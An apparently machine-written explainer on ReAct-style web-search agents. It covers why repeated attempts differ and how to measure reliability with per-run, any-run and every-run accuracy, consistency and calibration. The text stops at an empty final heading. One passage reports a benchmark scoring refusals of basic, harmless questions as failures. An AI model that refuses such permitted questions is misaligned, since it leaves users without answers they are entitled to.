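# Web-search agents that reason and act: how retries and tool use affect the reliability of factual answers

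## How an agent that reasons and searches works

A web-search agent is a program that answers questions by having a language model run searches, read the results and choose what to look up next. Most of these agents follow a pattern called ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting", which Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google Research introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a line or two of reasoning, issues a search, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. AI companies have since built the same loop into commercial chatbots and "deep research" tools that write long reports.

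An agent asked the same factual question twice may give a right answer once and a wrong one the other time. Five attempts are more likely than one to include a right answer, but the user normally receives only one answer. Extra attempts improve that answer only if there is a way to tell the right attempts from the wrong ones.

### Tokens, tool calls and the context window

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Separate code, called the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

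A model can pick the next token in two main ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and the resulting text is called sampled output. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Raising it evens out the probabilities, and lowering it concentrates them on the most probable token.

On its own, a model only emits text, so it can't open a web page. To make an agent, a programmer describes some tools in the prompt (the text that goes into the model) and wraps the model in ordinary code. To search, the model emits a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names the tool and the query. The code runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,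 and a search agent runs the same way. The cycle stops when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the text in its context. Codex resends the entire conversation with every call. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can read and write, combined, in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls on one task can fill it. When the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction. This is a hazard for a search agent because a passage from an early search may then remain only in condensed form, perhaps without an important date or qualification.

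### The loop and its notation

Before ReAct, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering but does not consult outside sources, so a factual error in the first step carries through to the answer. Other systems took actions without writing out any reasoning. In ReAct, Yao and colleagues had the model write its reasoning and actions in one stream of text.

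Let A be the set of actions an agent can take, such as running a search. After an action, the environment (the search engine, the website, anything outside the model) returns an observation. ReAct enlarges the set of actions to

Â = A ∪ L,

where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action that comes from L is a thought. If the context is c and the model writes the thought τ, the context becomes (c, τ), and nothing else happens: no search runs and no observation comes back. A thought changes the context and leaves the world alone.

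A thought affects what the agent does next because every later token depends on the context. Once the context includes a note that a page doesn't mention the eastern sector, a follow-up search for "eastern sector" becomes much more likely. Yao and colleagues use thoughts to split a question into parts, extract facts from long results, do simple arithmetic, suggest a new query when a search fails, and put the answer together. Because the set of possible thoughts is unlimited, learning to write useful ones from scratch would be very hard, so the method needs a model that already has a strong command of language.

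For factual questions, thoughts and actions alternate. The description in *DLLM-Searcher* (2026), with the symbols adapted, starts from c₀ = (S, Q), where S is the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and Q is the user's question. At step n the model reads cₙ₋₁ and writes a thought τₙ and an action aₙ. The environment returns an observation oₙ, and the code appends all three:

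cₙ = (cₙ₋₁, τₙ, aₙ, oₙ).

The loop ends when the action is a final answer. One pass from c₀ to that answer is an attempt, which papers also call a run, rollout or trajectory. The recurrence only adds to the context, so unless the developer builds in compaction, a useless page from step 2 is still there at step 9, along with any wrong conclusions the model drew from it.

### One question, worked through

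The original agent had a Wikipedia tool with three commands. Search takes a page name and returns the page's first five sentences or, if no page has that name, five similar names. Lookup takes a string and returns the next sentence on the page that contains it, much like Ctrl+F in a browser. Finish submits an answer and ends the attempt.

One example question in the paper is about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) The agent has to identify the area before it can look up its elevation range. The thoughts and observations here are shortened.

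| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the orogeny, find where its eastern sector goes, then find that area's elevation | Search: Colorado orogeny | A mountain-building episode in and around Colorado |
| 2 | No mention of the eastern sector, so look for it | Lookup: eastern sector | The eastern sector reaches into the High Plains |
| 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains | Search: High Plains | The name covers two distinct land regions |
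| 4 | Search for the American region instead | Search: High Plains (United States) | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, east to west |
| 5 | That range is the answer | Finish: 1,800 to 7,000 feet | None |

The agent goes wrong at step 3. There are High Plains in the United States and in Australia, and the page titled just "High Plains" only distinguishes between them. The search returned a page with text, so code couldn't detect a failure, but the text didn't give an elevation.

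The recovery depends entirely on the thought in step 4. Colorado is in the United States, so the American region is the one to search, though that reason does not appear in the thought. If the model had searched for the Australian region instead, nothing in the loop would have stopped it. The search would have returned a sound article about the wrong mountains, and the attempt could have ended with a precise but wrong elevation range. The basic loop has no separate checker, so an attempt corrects itself only when the model happens to judge the last observation inadequate in its next thought.

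The trace is also tidier than real runs tend to be, because Yao and colleagues wrote it by hand. It was one of six worked examples they put in the prompt before each new multi-step question to show the model the format.

### From a Wikipedia tool to live search

Yao and colleagues deliberately gave the model a weak search tool. It could mostly fetch only a small part of a page, and only by the page's exact name, so it was much weaker than the retrieval software of the time. They wanted to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to force the model to find things by reasoning about what to look for. Their main experiments, on multi-step questions and on claims to verify, used Google's PaLM-540B without changing its weights (the numbers set by training), so the model's only instruction in the method came from the few examples in the prompt.

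Developers now train this behaviour into models. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) describes OpenAI's o3 as one of the first tool-using reasoning models to reach users at scale. Search agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many questions, a scoring rule rewards good attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make such attempts more likely. According to *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), the training questions are typically synthetic and require the agent to find several linked facts, with details deliberately obscured to make the search harder.

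The tools have changed too. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal set in which a web search returns a title, an address and a short snippet for each result, and the agent needs a second tool to fetch and read a page. The agent in *Chaining the Evidence* has one tool that opens a page but shows only the top of it, and another that finds a keyword on the open page, which is almost the same as the old lookup command. The browsing tool in *LiteResearcher* (2026) returns a summary of the page written to fit the agent's query. This saves a lot of context, but the summary may leave out a sentence the model needs.

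Some agents also send several queries at once. The one in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) can send up to three per turn. It has no tool for visiting pages, and its searches return cleaned passages of text directly. It trained on searches of ClueWeb22, a frozen snapshot of the web, and was tested with a live search engine.

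Commercial services run the same loop of thought, action and observation but hide most of it. With Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude chooses when to search, Anthropic's servers run the searches, possibly several times within one request, and the reply cites its sources. Developers can cap the number of searches per turn. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes a feature Anthropic added in February 2026 that lets Claude write and run code to filter the results before they enter the context.

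### What people mean by a retry

The word "retry" covers at least four different operations, and a fix for one problem can be useless for another.

The simplest kind of retry is resending a failed call. When a search request times out, the surrounding code sends the same request again, often without the model seeing the failure. This works for temporary faults but not for a page that no longer exists. Some developers instead pass the error message to the model as an observation, and the model then has to issue the call again with the error in its context.

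Between steps 3 and 4 of the worked example, the model reworded its query because the previous call had succeeded but returned nothing useful. Resending and rewording are both in-run retries, because they happen within one attempt. The model can learn from what went wrong, but everything that misled it stays in the context window, and each retry uses up more of that window.

Restarting the question is a bigger step: a fresh attempt in which the code discards the context and returns to c₀, which contains only the instructions and the question. This removes any misreading from the first attempt, along with every useful page found during it. Some developers start the fresh attempt with notes from the old one, which bring back the useful findings and possibly the misreading.

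A developer can also run several fresh attempts in parallel. This takes little more time than one attempt if the hardware is available, but it costs several times as much, and the agent can't use what it learns in one attempt to improve another. It also leaves the developer with several candidate answers and no obvious way to choose between them. Researchers who test agents this way usually report any-run accuracy (the share of questions that at least one attempt gets right) or every-run accuracy (the share that all attempts get right). Neither measures the accuracy of the single answer a user would see. Parallel queries differ from parallel attempts because the results of all queries in a step go into the same context and lead to one answer.

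Papers don't use the word "retries" consistently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses it for complete new runs of a coding agent, while a web engineer would probably think of resent requests. A claim that retries help therefore means very little unless it's clear which kind the writer means.

### Why two attempts differ

Restarting a question can help only if the agent may act differently the next time, and sampling is the most obvious reason that it does. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variation between agent runs, gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next actions, with probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. These probabilities imply that two independent runs choose the same action about 47% of the time. Halving the temperature raises the probability of the most likely action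 to 87%, and the two runs then agree about 76% of the time.

A one-word difference between two attempts can send them in different directions. In conversation, a different word often means the same thing, but an agent may use that word in a search query. A different query brings back different pages, which then affect all of the agent's later reasoning. Bjarnason and colleagues describe the same pattern in coding agents, where small early differences between runs grow into different solution strategies.

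Setting the temperature to zero, so that the decoder always takes the top token, doesn't fully remove the randomness. The AI company Thinking Machines explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. One user's token scores therefore vary slightly with how many requests other users send. This is usually harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can swap them, and the texts diverge from there. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes this unintentional randomness from the intentional randomness that temperature produces, and notes that it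 can also arise because successive requests may go to different chips.

Runs can also differ because of things outside the model, even when researchers fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws. *QRAE* (2026), whose experiments pair their runs by seed, notes that the results from its live search service can change from one run to the next. Timeouts affect only some attempts. Web pages change as well. The Wikipedia article in the worked example now gives the High Plains a range of about 1,500 to 6,000 feet, so an agent that repeated those five steps perfectly today would reach a different answer from the one in the paper. To get repeatable runs, researchers also have to freeze the environment, by replaying recorded search results or by searching a fixed snapshot such as ClueWeb22.

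The model's weights, its instructions and, mostly, the search engine's top results stay the same from one attempt to the next. Attempts vary most where the model's probabilities are spread across several options, as in the toy example. If the model instead gives a misleading first query a 99% probability, there is about a 95% chance that five independent attempts will all start with it.

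## Measuring whether an agent answers correctly every time

To measure how reliably an agent answers, a tester has to ask it the same questions several times, from a clean context each time, and grade every answer. Reliability can't be judged from the randomness in the agent's sampling, because two attempts can search quite differently and still reach the same answer. The grades can be summarised in several ways, and the choice makes a large difference.

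### Three rates from one set of results

Suppose an agent attempts each question in a test k times. Per-run accuracy is the share of all attempts that succeed. Any-run accuracy, which needs only one success per question, appears in papers as pass@k, and every-run accuracy, which needs k out of k, as pass^k. If question t has probability pₜ of a correct answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the expected values are

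per-run = average over questions of pₜ

any-run = average over questions of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ

every-run = average over questions of pₜᵏ

Running an agent more times on each question makes the estimate of its per-run accuracy steadier but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. As the number of runs, k, grows, any-run accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly at least once) can only rise and every-run accuracy (the share answered correctly every time) can only fall, so neither is very informative unless k is also reported.

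Consider two systems with a per-run accuracy of 60%. System A has a 60% chance of getting any question right on any attempt. System B always gets the same 60% of the questions right and the other 40% wrong.

| Attempts per question | A, any-run | A, every-run | B, any-run | B, every-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 21.6% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 7.8% | 60% | 60% |
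| 10 | 99.99% | 0.6% | 60% | 60% |

A test that runs each question once can't tell these systems apart. Yet with ten attempts per question and a perfect way of choosing among the answers, system A would go from 60% to almost 100%, while system B would stay at 60%. System B fails on the same 40% of questions each time, so a developer can find those questions and work on them. But its errors are harder for users to notice, because someone who doubts an answer from system A and asks again will often get a different one, which is at least a warning, while system B repeats its mistake.

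A tester who has run n attempts at a question can estimate both rates for any k up to n. If c attempts succeed, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no failure, or C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. Statisticians call such averages U-statistics. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, propose using them to test whether an agent's output stays consistent when a request is reworded without changing its meaning.

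It is easy to read too much into the estimate when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing information-retrieval agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 ways to pick eight trials avoids both failures, so the estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The formula is right on average over many questions, but for one question and ten trials, its estimate of pass^8 can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%.

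### A documentation assistant asked 739 questions ten times

Real agents fall somewhere between systems A and B. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) measured quite precisely where one of them falls. The three Adobe researchers studied a deployed assistant that answers questions about software products. It searches a company's documentation instead of the open web, but otherwise works like the agents described so far. The model sets the number of queries to send at once.

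Each of the 739 questions came with one known page that answers it. Gupta and colleagues ran every question ten times with the model, tools, documents and decoding settings fixed, and counted an attempt as a hit if the agent retrieved that page. The agent retrieved the page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions (the any-run hit rate) and in all ten runs for 50.9% (the every-run rate). It retrieved the page in 61.5% of the 7,390 attempts (the per-run rate).

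The any-run rate minus the every-run rate is 18.5%, so about 137 questions had mixed results. The agent found the page every time for about 376 questions and never for about 226, so repetition could change the outcome only for those 137 across these ten attempts. If every question had shared the same 61.5% chance, the any-run rate would have been almost 100% and the every-run rate 0.8%. This agent is therefore much closer to system B than to system A. A perfect method of picking the best of the ten attempts would have raised its hit rate from 61.5% to 69.4%, leaving about three questions in ten without the right page.

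The boundaries between the groups are approximate. A question with a 10% chance of being answered correctly on each attempt has a 35% chance of being answered wrong ten times in a row, so some of the 226 would probably be mixed in a longer test.

Retrieving the right page is also only a proxy for answering correctly, because the agent can answer correctly from a different page or get the answer wrong with the right page in its context. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared the ten answers to each question, which form 45 pairs, and had a language model judge whether the two answers in each pair were equivalent. It judged 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, to be different. Answers can thus vary even on questions where the agent finds the page every time.

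Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for this judgement. Across the pairs, BERTScore, which compares meaning, averaged 0.90, while BLEU, which compares wording, averaged 0.49, so a test for identical text would constantly raise false alarms. A high BERTScore does not guarantee that two answers agree either, because one word can reverse an answer. When asked what a development sandbox is, the agent wrote in one attempt that production sandboxes cannot be reset and in another that they can, with caution.

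### Where the attempts parted

When two attempts gave different answers, Gupta and colleagues compared the logs to find the first step where the agent behaved differently.

| First difference between the two attempts | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches (number, type or content of the queries) | 43.9% |
| Final text only, after equivalent searches | 18.0% |
| Written reasoning | 17.0% |
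| One attempt took more steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single difference, accounting for 20.1% of pairs and included in the top row, was the number of parallel queries in the first round of searching. For example, the agent began with four searches in one attempt and three in another when asked about admin and usage reporting in one product. A developer could remove this difference by having ordinary code set the number of queries. Gupta and colleagues suggest something similar but have not tested it, and the gain might be small. Their procedure assigns each pair to its earliest detectable difference, which may not be what changed the answer. A different number of queries is also very easy to detect, while a difference in wording counts only when similarity falls below a threshold they chose.

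Some variation would remain even if the searches were held constant. In 185 pairs, the two answers made directly contradictory factual claims after equivalent searches.

The researchers also compared the agent with a simpler system that searches once and then answers. The simpler system found the right page about as often as the agent (61.8% against 61.5%). In 89.8% of the attempts where the agent found the right page, it kept searching afterwards. The agent's answers were much more comprehensive (97.0% against 74.4%), but the retrieved documents supported a smaller share of its claims (82.9% against 95.7%, a measure called groundedness), and the share of accurate claims was 1.9 points lower. This trade-off may suit a user who wants a broad overview, but it looks bad for someone who needs one fact. These quality scores come from a GPT-4o judge that Gupta and colleagues did not check against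 human graders, and the study covers only one product, so the direction of the differences is more trustworthy than their size.

### The Princeton reliability metrics

Any-run and every-run accuracy measure only whether answers are right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of twelve metrics, modelled on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and groups them into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Three of the metrics matter most for factual answers. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

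Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a question agree. If p̂ₜ is the share of attempts at question t that succeed, and T is the number of questions,

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

With five attempts, a question scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed or four fail, and 0.04 if three succeed or three fail. System B would therefore score the maximum of 1 while getting 40% of its answers wrong, so the score is useful only alongside an accuracy figure.

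Its value also depends on the number of attempts, because a few attempts will often agree by luck. System A's true score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04, but a tester would get about 0.23 on average with five attempts per question and about 0.14 with ten. Scores from tests with different numbers of attempts are not comparable.

Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page that documents the project's metrics, gives another formula for consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the sample variance of the outcomes to p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ), with negative results set to 0. For any question with mixed outcomes over K attempts, that ratio is K/(K − 1), which is more than 1. Four successes out of five therefore score 0, the same as two out of five, and the metric measures only the share of questions on which all attempts agree. According to the published paper's acknowledgments, four readers spotted a mistake in the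 outcome-consistency calculation of an earlier preprint. Anyone who quotes a Princeton-style consistency score should check which formula produced it.

Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then sorted the N answers into groups with similar ratings and computed

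calibration = 1 − Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) |yᵢ − cᵢ|,

where group i has nᵢ answers, of which a share yᵢ are correct, and an average confidence of cᵢ. Say an agent gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right, then gives 50 answers at 60% and gets 30 right. The first group is off by 0.2 and the second by nothing, so calibration is 0.9.

An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate its good answers from its bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure that ability separately as discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Their measure compares different tasks, so an agent might score well simply by recognising hard questions, which wouldn't necessarily help anyone choose between two attempts at the same question.

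Fault robustness measures how well accuracy holds up when tools break:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1).

Rabanser and colleagues injected timeouts, server errors, rate limits and similar faults into 20% of tool calls, and most models scored close to the maximum. The test's design may explain much of this. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around the tool makes up to three recovery attempts, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it returns an error. All three would fail for only about a tenth of the faults, so an error would reach the model in roughly 2% of calls. A run with ten tool calls would have about a 19% chance of including even one error.

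### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the agents used a ReAct-style loop to attempt them. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the group used only the 26 airline tasks whose answer keys had passed an outside check.

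Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little, and barely at all on GAIA, the benchmark closer to web search. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, even with the temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, meaning they became better at estimating how often they are right overall. Discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are wrong, did not improve on GAIA, and some of the newest models got worse at it.

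The gap between accuracy and overall reliability depends partly on how the group built the overall score, which is an average of averages. Outcome consistency has a weight of one ninth, as do taking similar actions in a similar order and using similar amounts of time and money. An agent that reached the right answer by a different route each time would lose points, which seems wrong for factual questions. Two more ninths go to robustness against faults and against changes in data formats, where most models were already near the maximum and had little room to improve. The findings on outcome consistency and discrimination are stronger evidence because they don't depend on these weights.

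A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, raised related objections: the paper doesn't explain how to adapt the equal weights to a particular use, the twelve metrics may overlap, and two general-purpose benchmarks can't represent medicine or law. The reviewer also distrusts models' ratings of their own confidence, because rewording the request can change them. Rabanser and colleagues reply that outside users of commercial models usually have no other kind of confidence estimate, and they acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective. They also answer the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right is consistent, but current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different patterns.

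### Consistency in the newest models

The strongest current models make fewer errors, and the errors they still make recur on the same questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 recent models six times on each of 544 short questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The models had no search or other tools, so the results concern the language model alone.

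The table gives four of the 18. Its third column is one-try accuracy raised to the fourth power, the score a model would get if it were equally likely to answer wrong on every question.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries, if errors fell evenly | Right on all four tries, measured | Right on all 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
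| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 83.5% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76.1% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16. Much of that drop comes from having to answer four different questions correctly. Repeating an identical question lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by only 0.3 points. The measured four-try scores are far higher than they would be if failures were spread evenly, because failures cluster, as they did for the Adobe assistant. On average, about half of each model's shortfall on the 16-try measure came from questions it got wrong in all six attempts, which retrying with the same prompt is unlikely to fix.

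These percentages are a poor guide to how reliable a search agent will be. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

Agents score much lower on longer tasks that use tools. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of 97 data-analysis tasks modelled on industrial quality control. Each agent solved between 23% and 37% of the tasks at least once, and between 10% and 29% all three times. In 18 of the tasks, an early result should make the agent switch to a different analysis. Only two of the 13 agents solved any of these 18 tasks all three times.

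Repeated runs can also distinguish between agents when a single accuracy score no longer does. Agents have nearly reached the maximum accuracy on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) therefore runs five versions of OpenAI's Codex agent for five extra trials each and compares them on the Princeton measures of consistency and confidence.

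### How to run the measurement

The number of runs depends on what the tester wants to know. For average accuracy, adding questions helps much more than repeating them. On the Adobe figures, one attempt at each of 739 questions gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Ten attempts at each would reduce that only to about 1.6, because the agent gets most questions either right every time or wrong every time. Doubling the number of questions, with one attempt at each, would reduce it to about 1.3 with a fifth as many attempts.

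Repeated attempts help identify questions that the agent answers correctly only some of the time. Five attempts per question, as in the Princeton study, is a reasonable minimum, and ten is better when the answers matter. If an agent gets a question wrong 10% of the time, it still has a 59% chance of answering correctly on all five attempts and a 35% chance on all ten. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of only 74%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends additional runs where results vary or mistakes are costly. A tester who adds runs for only some questions should still compute the headline rates using the same number of runs for every question.

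Everything the tester controls should stay the same between runs, including the model version, instructions, tools, decoding settings and step limit. Each attempt needs a clean context, with any cache that could return an earlier answer turned off. Replaying recorded search results isolates the agent's own variation, because on the live web an updated index can change a correct answer. When comparing two agents on the live web, alternating their attempts over the same few days is safer than finishing one agent before starting the other.

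Every-run accuracy is very sensitive to grading mistakes, so the grader needs as much care as the agent. If an agent answers a question correctly ten times and the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers at random, there is an 18% chance that at least one answer will be marked wrong. Setting the grader's temperature to zero doesn't solve this, since the wording of the answer changes from one attempt to the next. A person should read the answers to at least a sample of the questions with mixed grades before anyone concludes that the agent is inconsistent.

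A test needs a rule, set before it starts, for scoring refusals, timeouts and empty replies. Kelly and colleagues counted them all as failures. They included refusals because they think models should not refuse such basic, harmless questions. They also published the scores with refusals, replies cut off at the length limit and technical errors counted as correct, which raised Claude Fable 5.2's 16-try score from 73.7% to 76.9%.

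The report should give per-run, any-run and every-run accuracy together, along with k and the number of questions the agent answered correctly zero times, once, and so on up to k times. These counts fit on one line and show whether an agent resembles system A or system B. Margins of error should come from resampling whole questions, since ten attempts at one question are not independent. Stated confidence and groundedness should have separate columns. The financial-services profile also separates its metrics, and recommends that testers set minimum results before the runs begin.

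*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two versions of an agent on the same tasks using two statistical tests. McNemar's test considers only the tasks that one version solves every time and the other does not, and tests whether more of them favor one version. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task, so it can detect an improvement from two successes in five attempts to four.

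If the product makes several attempts and picks one answer, the whole process, from the question to the answer the user sees, counts as a single run. The tester has to repeat that process, because the any-run accuracy of the attempts inside it is only an upper limit on the accuracy of the final answers.

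## Deciding whether to search: what it adds and what it costs

An agent with a search tool can still answer closed-book, from what the model learned in training. Developers can let the model decide whether to search, require a search for every question, or set a rule for when to search. Searching supplies facts that the model never learned or recalls incorrectly. It also uses tokens and takes time, and the results can lead a model to answer a question that has no answer.

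### The original ReAct experiments

In 2022, Yao and colleagues compared search with memory on two benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The model received only the question or claim, so it had to remember the facts or search for them.

| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, % exact match | FEVER, % correct |
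|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Searching without written thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Vote over 21 samples of reasoning alone | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct first, then the vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct scored 4.6 points higher than reasoning alone on FEVER and 2 points lower on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues suggest that looking things up matters more on FEVER because a true claim and a false one may differ only slightly. Systems trained specifically for these benchmarks scored far higher, at 89.5 on FEVER and 67.5 on HotpotQA.

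To see why search hadn't helped on HotpotQA, the researchers read 200 attempts by hand, 50 right and 50 wrong from each method. Reasoning alone had invented a fact or a reasoning step in 56% of its failures, and ReAct in none. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone, and uninformative searches accounted for another 23%. Multiplying these shares by each method's failure rate gives a rough picture across all HotpotQA questions:

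| What went wrong | Reasoning alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 40% | 0% |
| Faulty reasoning | 11% | 34% |
| Searches that found nothing useful | none possible | 17% |
| Right answer, rejected for its wording | 20% | 21% |

Without search, invented facts caused failures on about 40% of questions. Search eliminated these failures, but the agent failed on about as many questions because of additional reasoning errors and useless searches. A common reasoning error was a loop in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. These estimates are based on only 50 failures per method, so some could be off by ten percentage points.

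The last row suggests that both methods actually answered about half the questions correctly, since exact matching rejects right answers that are worded slightly differently. The scores also don't show that 14% of the correct answers from reasoning alone relied on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% of those from ReAct.

Yao and colleagues also found early evidence that training matters more than prompting. With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods. After they trained those versions on 3,000 correct attempts, ReAct became the best, and the trained 62-billion-parameter version beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter version. Training a model to answer from memory helped much less. The researchers think this is because it mostly teaches the model particular facts, while training on searches teaches it how to find facts.

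### Switching between memory and search

The best scores came from two simple rules for switching methods. Both use a vote, in which the model answers closed-book 21 times at a temperature of 0.7 and the most common answer wins.

One rule starts with ReAct and falls back on the vote if the agent hasn't answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. These limits lose few correct answers, because only about 1% of correct attempts used that many steps. The other rule starts with the vote and runs ReAct if the leading answer gets fewer than half the votes.

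Each rule works because it relies on a sign of failure that can be detected without knowing the right answer. An attempt that runs out of steps has produced no answer, so replacing it can only help. A split vote suggests that the model doesn't know the fact, which is when a search is most likely to be worthwhile. The two methods also fail for different reasons, so one can often answer a question that the other can't.

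Both signs miss some wrong answers, since ReAct can finish on time with a wrong answer and 21 samples can agree on a false one. The gains over the vote alone were 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER. On HotpotQA, that was less than the 4 points voting had added over a single sample of reasoning. However, the combinations needed only three to five samples to match the 21-sample vote.

### Do the written thoughts matter?

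ReAct scored only about two points higher than plain searching on each benchmark, so it is unclear how much the thoughts contribute. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, using ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on the toilet. In Yao and colleagues' earlier experiments with the same game, the agent won 71% of games with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts.

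The Arizona State University researchers changed only the two worked examples in the prompt and measured the share of games won.

| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
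| One example from a different kind of task | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Both examples from a different kind of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

All three GPT models did better when the thoughts came in one block at the start, so mixing thoughts with actions did not explain their success. Although the stock phrase had no information about the task, it badly hurt only Claude's performance. All four models did far worse when neither example matched the task, and Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating similar examples. GPT-3.5 Instruct also followed 40% of its thoughts with an invalid action, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the thoughts were guiding its actions.

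The smaller differences are uncertain because GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games per condition. For GPT-4, the gap between 23.3% and 36.6% is 14 wins against 22. The drop in the last row is far too large to be chance.

The test is weaker evidence about web search, because Verma and colleagues deliberately limited it to planning in one game, where much the same plan works every time. A search agent often can't plan that far ahead. In the Colorado example, the model couldn't have known that "High Plains" was ambiguous until it had read the page. The models were also from 2024 or earlier and learned the format from the prompt. Developers now train agents on large numbers of searches, so a mismatched example should matter much less. A trained agent may still do worse on questions unlike those in its training, but this experiment can't show whether that happens.

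### Searching for answers that don't exist

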